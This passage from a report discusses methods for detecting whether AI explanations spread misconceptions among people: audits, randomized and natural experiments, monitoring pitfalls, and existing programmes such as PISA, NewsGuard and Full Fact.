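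### Auditing work in a profession

Outcome audits examine decisions that people have made at work. Reviewers might check a sample of published papers each year for misread *p*-values, or compare doctors' prescriptions with the evidence. The advantage is that these decisions affect people, whereas a wrong answer on a test may not.

Most decisions would not reveal drift, because a subtly flawed understanding still gives the right result in ordinary cases. Reviewers need cases in which a person with the misconception would decide differently. If only 5% of cases are like that, they would have to go through about 5,800 to find 290.

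An outcome audit, like a count of software vulnerabilities, also can't show why someone made a mistake. To find out, reviewers would have to give the people involved a short unaided test.

The choice of outcome matters too. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba in which an AI assistant for customer service staff raised customers' ratings and lowered dissatisfaction. An objective measure of service quality, based on what happened over the next three days, didn't change significantly. An audit based on customer satisfaction would have recorded an improvement that the objective measure didn't confirm.

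### Separating AI from other causes

A misconception could become more common for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new curriculum. The cleanest way to test whether AI is responsible is a randomized experiment. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) allowed a randomly chosen group of students to use ChatGPT while they learned, then tested everyone again in a later session without AI. The same design could measure a particular misconception if the later test included cases where the flaw in the AI's explanation leads to a wrong answer.

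People who are offered AI don't always use it, and some of the others find it elsewhere. *Generative AI in Action* deals with this by treating random access as the cause and then scaling up the effect:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference in outcome between the groups}}{\text{difference in the share who use AI}}$$

If access to AI raises the share of people who use it by 50 percentage points and the share who hold a misconception by three, then using AI raises the misconception rate by about six points among people who use it because they have access. This estimate is valid only if access affects the misconception only through a person's own AI use. A non-user who picks up the error from a colleague would break that condition.

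To detect drift over several years, researchers would probably have to rely on *staggered adoption*, in which some places get an AI system before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied an AI writing tool on Change.org that reached the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Suppose a misconception rises from 20% to 25% in regions that adopt an AI tutor early, and from 20% to 22% in regions that are still waiting. The tutor's effect would then be three percentage points, provided the regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Because this comparison involves four groups instead of two, detecting a two-point effect takes about 13,000 people in each group.

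Researchers could also look for drift when people lose access to AI. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023, and *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky in which less experienced programmers produced more and better work during the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) adds that the study found no significant overall effect and covered only a short period.

An AI outage could help to separate misconceptions from copying. If an error disappears from people's work during the outage, they were probably copying it, while if it remains, they more likely believe it. But an outage of a few days or weeks is too short to show whether a belief fades.

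New model releases may offer the best natural experiment. Suppose a new version corrects the explanation of one concept but still gets a similar one wrong. Researchers could then compare how well the same students understand the two concepts. Anything that affects students in general, such as a worse school year, would affect their understanding of both, so a difference that appeared after the release would point to the AI. Researchers would need to know which version people used and have an audit from before the release to show what changed.

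People who don't use AI make a poor comparison group for detecting drift. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that only 14% of 15-year-olds in its member countries had never or almost never used AI for schoolwork in 2025, and they tended to come from poorer families. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) argues that drift can also reach non-users through conversations with people who use AI. If so, the gap between users and non-users would understate the effect, and could close as a misconception spread to everyone.

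The 2026 paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* names "epistemic drift" as a risk and proposes "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. A school or training programme that kept AI out for this reason could also serve as a comparison group, though the people who chose it would not be typical.

### How monitoring can mislead

Leaked questions inflate the scores of both people and models. Epstein's secret questions guard against this, but a test that people take every year will leak gradually, and some test-takers will ask a chatbot about the questions afterwards. If the chatbot explains them correctly, the test reduces the misconception among the people it is supposed to measure.

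A misconception can also become more common among test-takers because the mix of people taking the test changes, even if nobody's beliefs do. Suppose that 20% of people with a degree in a subject have a misconception, compared with 40% of people without one. If the share of test-takers without a degree rises from 10% to 20%, the share with the misconception rises from 22% to 24%, which is as large as a year of the drift in the table above. Analysts can correct for this by weighting the groups, but only if they have recorded the relevant characteristics of the test-takers.

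Graders who rely on AI are a more serious problem, because they may share the error they are looking for. Gapminder used three AI models to grade chatbots' answers, which is reasonable when the models only have to match an answer to a key. Using them to grade explanations of *p*-values would be much riskier. Agreement between graders doesn't protect against shared errors, which are common among models. The AI judges in *Same Agent, Different Answers* agreed on 95.7% of comparisons, which shows that they were consistent, not that they were right. Human graders who learned the subject from the same AI could also miss its errors.

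Some questions have no settled answer. *AusClinBench* includes five immunisation questions on which the guideline gives no instruction, and the models gave one anyway in 82% of their answers. Monitoring can show that people have become more certain about such a question, but not that their view is a misconception, unless they mistakenly believe that experts have settled the matter.

### What existing programmes could do

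The largest regular test of people is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives to 15-year-olds every few years. More than 760,000 students from 91 countries and economies took part in the latest round (Schleicher, 2026, *PISA 2025*). That averages about 8,000 students for each, which in theory is enough to detect a change of two points. In practice the test is less sensitive, because students come from a limited number of schools and don't all answer the same questions.

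PISA's published averages can't show whether AI is causing drift. Between 2015 and 2025, scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science. Twenty points is roughly a year of learning. Schleicher points to screens, less reading for pleasure and changed attitudes to school since the pandemic, and notes that results in many countries had been stagnating or declining, in some cases for well over a decade. Students who didn't use AI for certain tasks, such as summarising texts, scored higher than those who did, but the data can't show that AI was the reason.

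Students' wrong answers could be more useful than their average scores. For any science questions that appeared unchanged in 2015 and 2025, analysts could compare which wrong options students chose and check those options against AI explanations. The timing helps because the 2015 round came well before ChatGPT, and by the 2025 round 46% of students in OECD countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD. Results from a separate assessment, Learning in the Digital World, are due in May 2027 (OECD, 2026).

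Licensing exams for doctors, lawyers and pilots could reveal drift within professions. Candidates work without AI, and examiners who reuse questions to keep scores comparable already have answers from different years to compare. But the exams mainly test newcomers, so they would miss beliefs that people pick up later in their careers. The answer key can also contain the misconception, in which case examiners would mark it correct.

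AI companies have the other half of the evidence. From their records, they could find how often people asked about a concept, which model version answered and what the explanation contained. They could also identify everyone who received an explanation that later proved wrong. But the records, like the WildChat conversations, don't show what those people believed a month later. Companies also have little incentive to publish evidence that their products spread misconceptions, so outside researchers would need access to the records in a way that protected users' privacy.

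Several organisations monitor chatbots, mostly on news. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in May 2026 on ten false claims then spreading online. NewsGuard's earlier *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in July 2025, and its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported 35% for August. The claims change with the news, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the chatbots and how much from harder claims. Asking the same questions each time would help separate the two.

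The European Broadcasting Union has also called independent monitoring essential, and it says it wants to continue its own study of AI assistants on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). ASIS International reports that an earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, compared with 37% in the EBU study.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a trial of AI models in February 2026 and found 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI and Google objected that it had tested the models through a channel for developers instead of testing the versions most people use, and Google added that the Google models tested were out of date. Full Fact says it couldn't tell which versions people were using, a problem that any outside audit will face unless companies disclose this information. It also says that no "independent, public interest mechanism" systematically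 evaluates AI services, and is developing its own benchmark.

Gapminder has come closest to combining AI audits with tests of people, because it has also given chatbots questions from its tests of public knowledge. Early in 2025 the chatbots far outperformed people but still had some misconceptions, according to WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a school's teaching page. Gapminder's questions cover facts about the world, though, not explanations of how things work. As of late 2026, no public programme appears to audit AI explanations of fixed concepts and also test, year after year, whether people without AI make the same errors.
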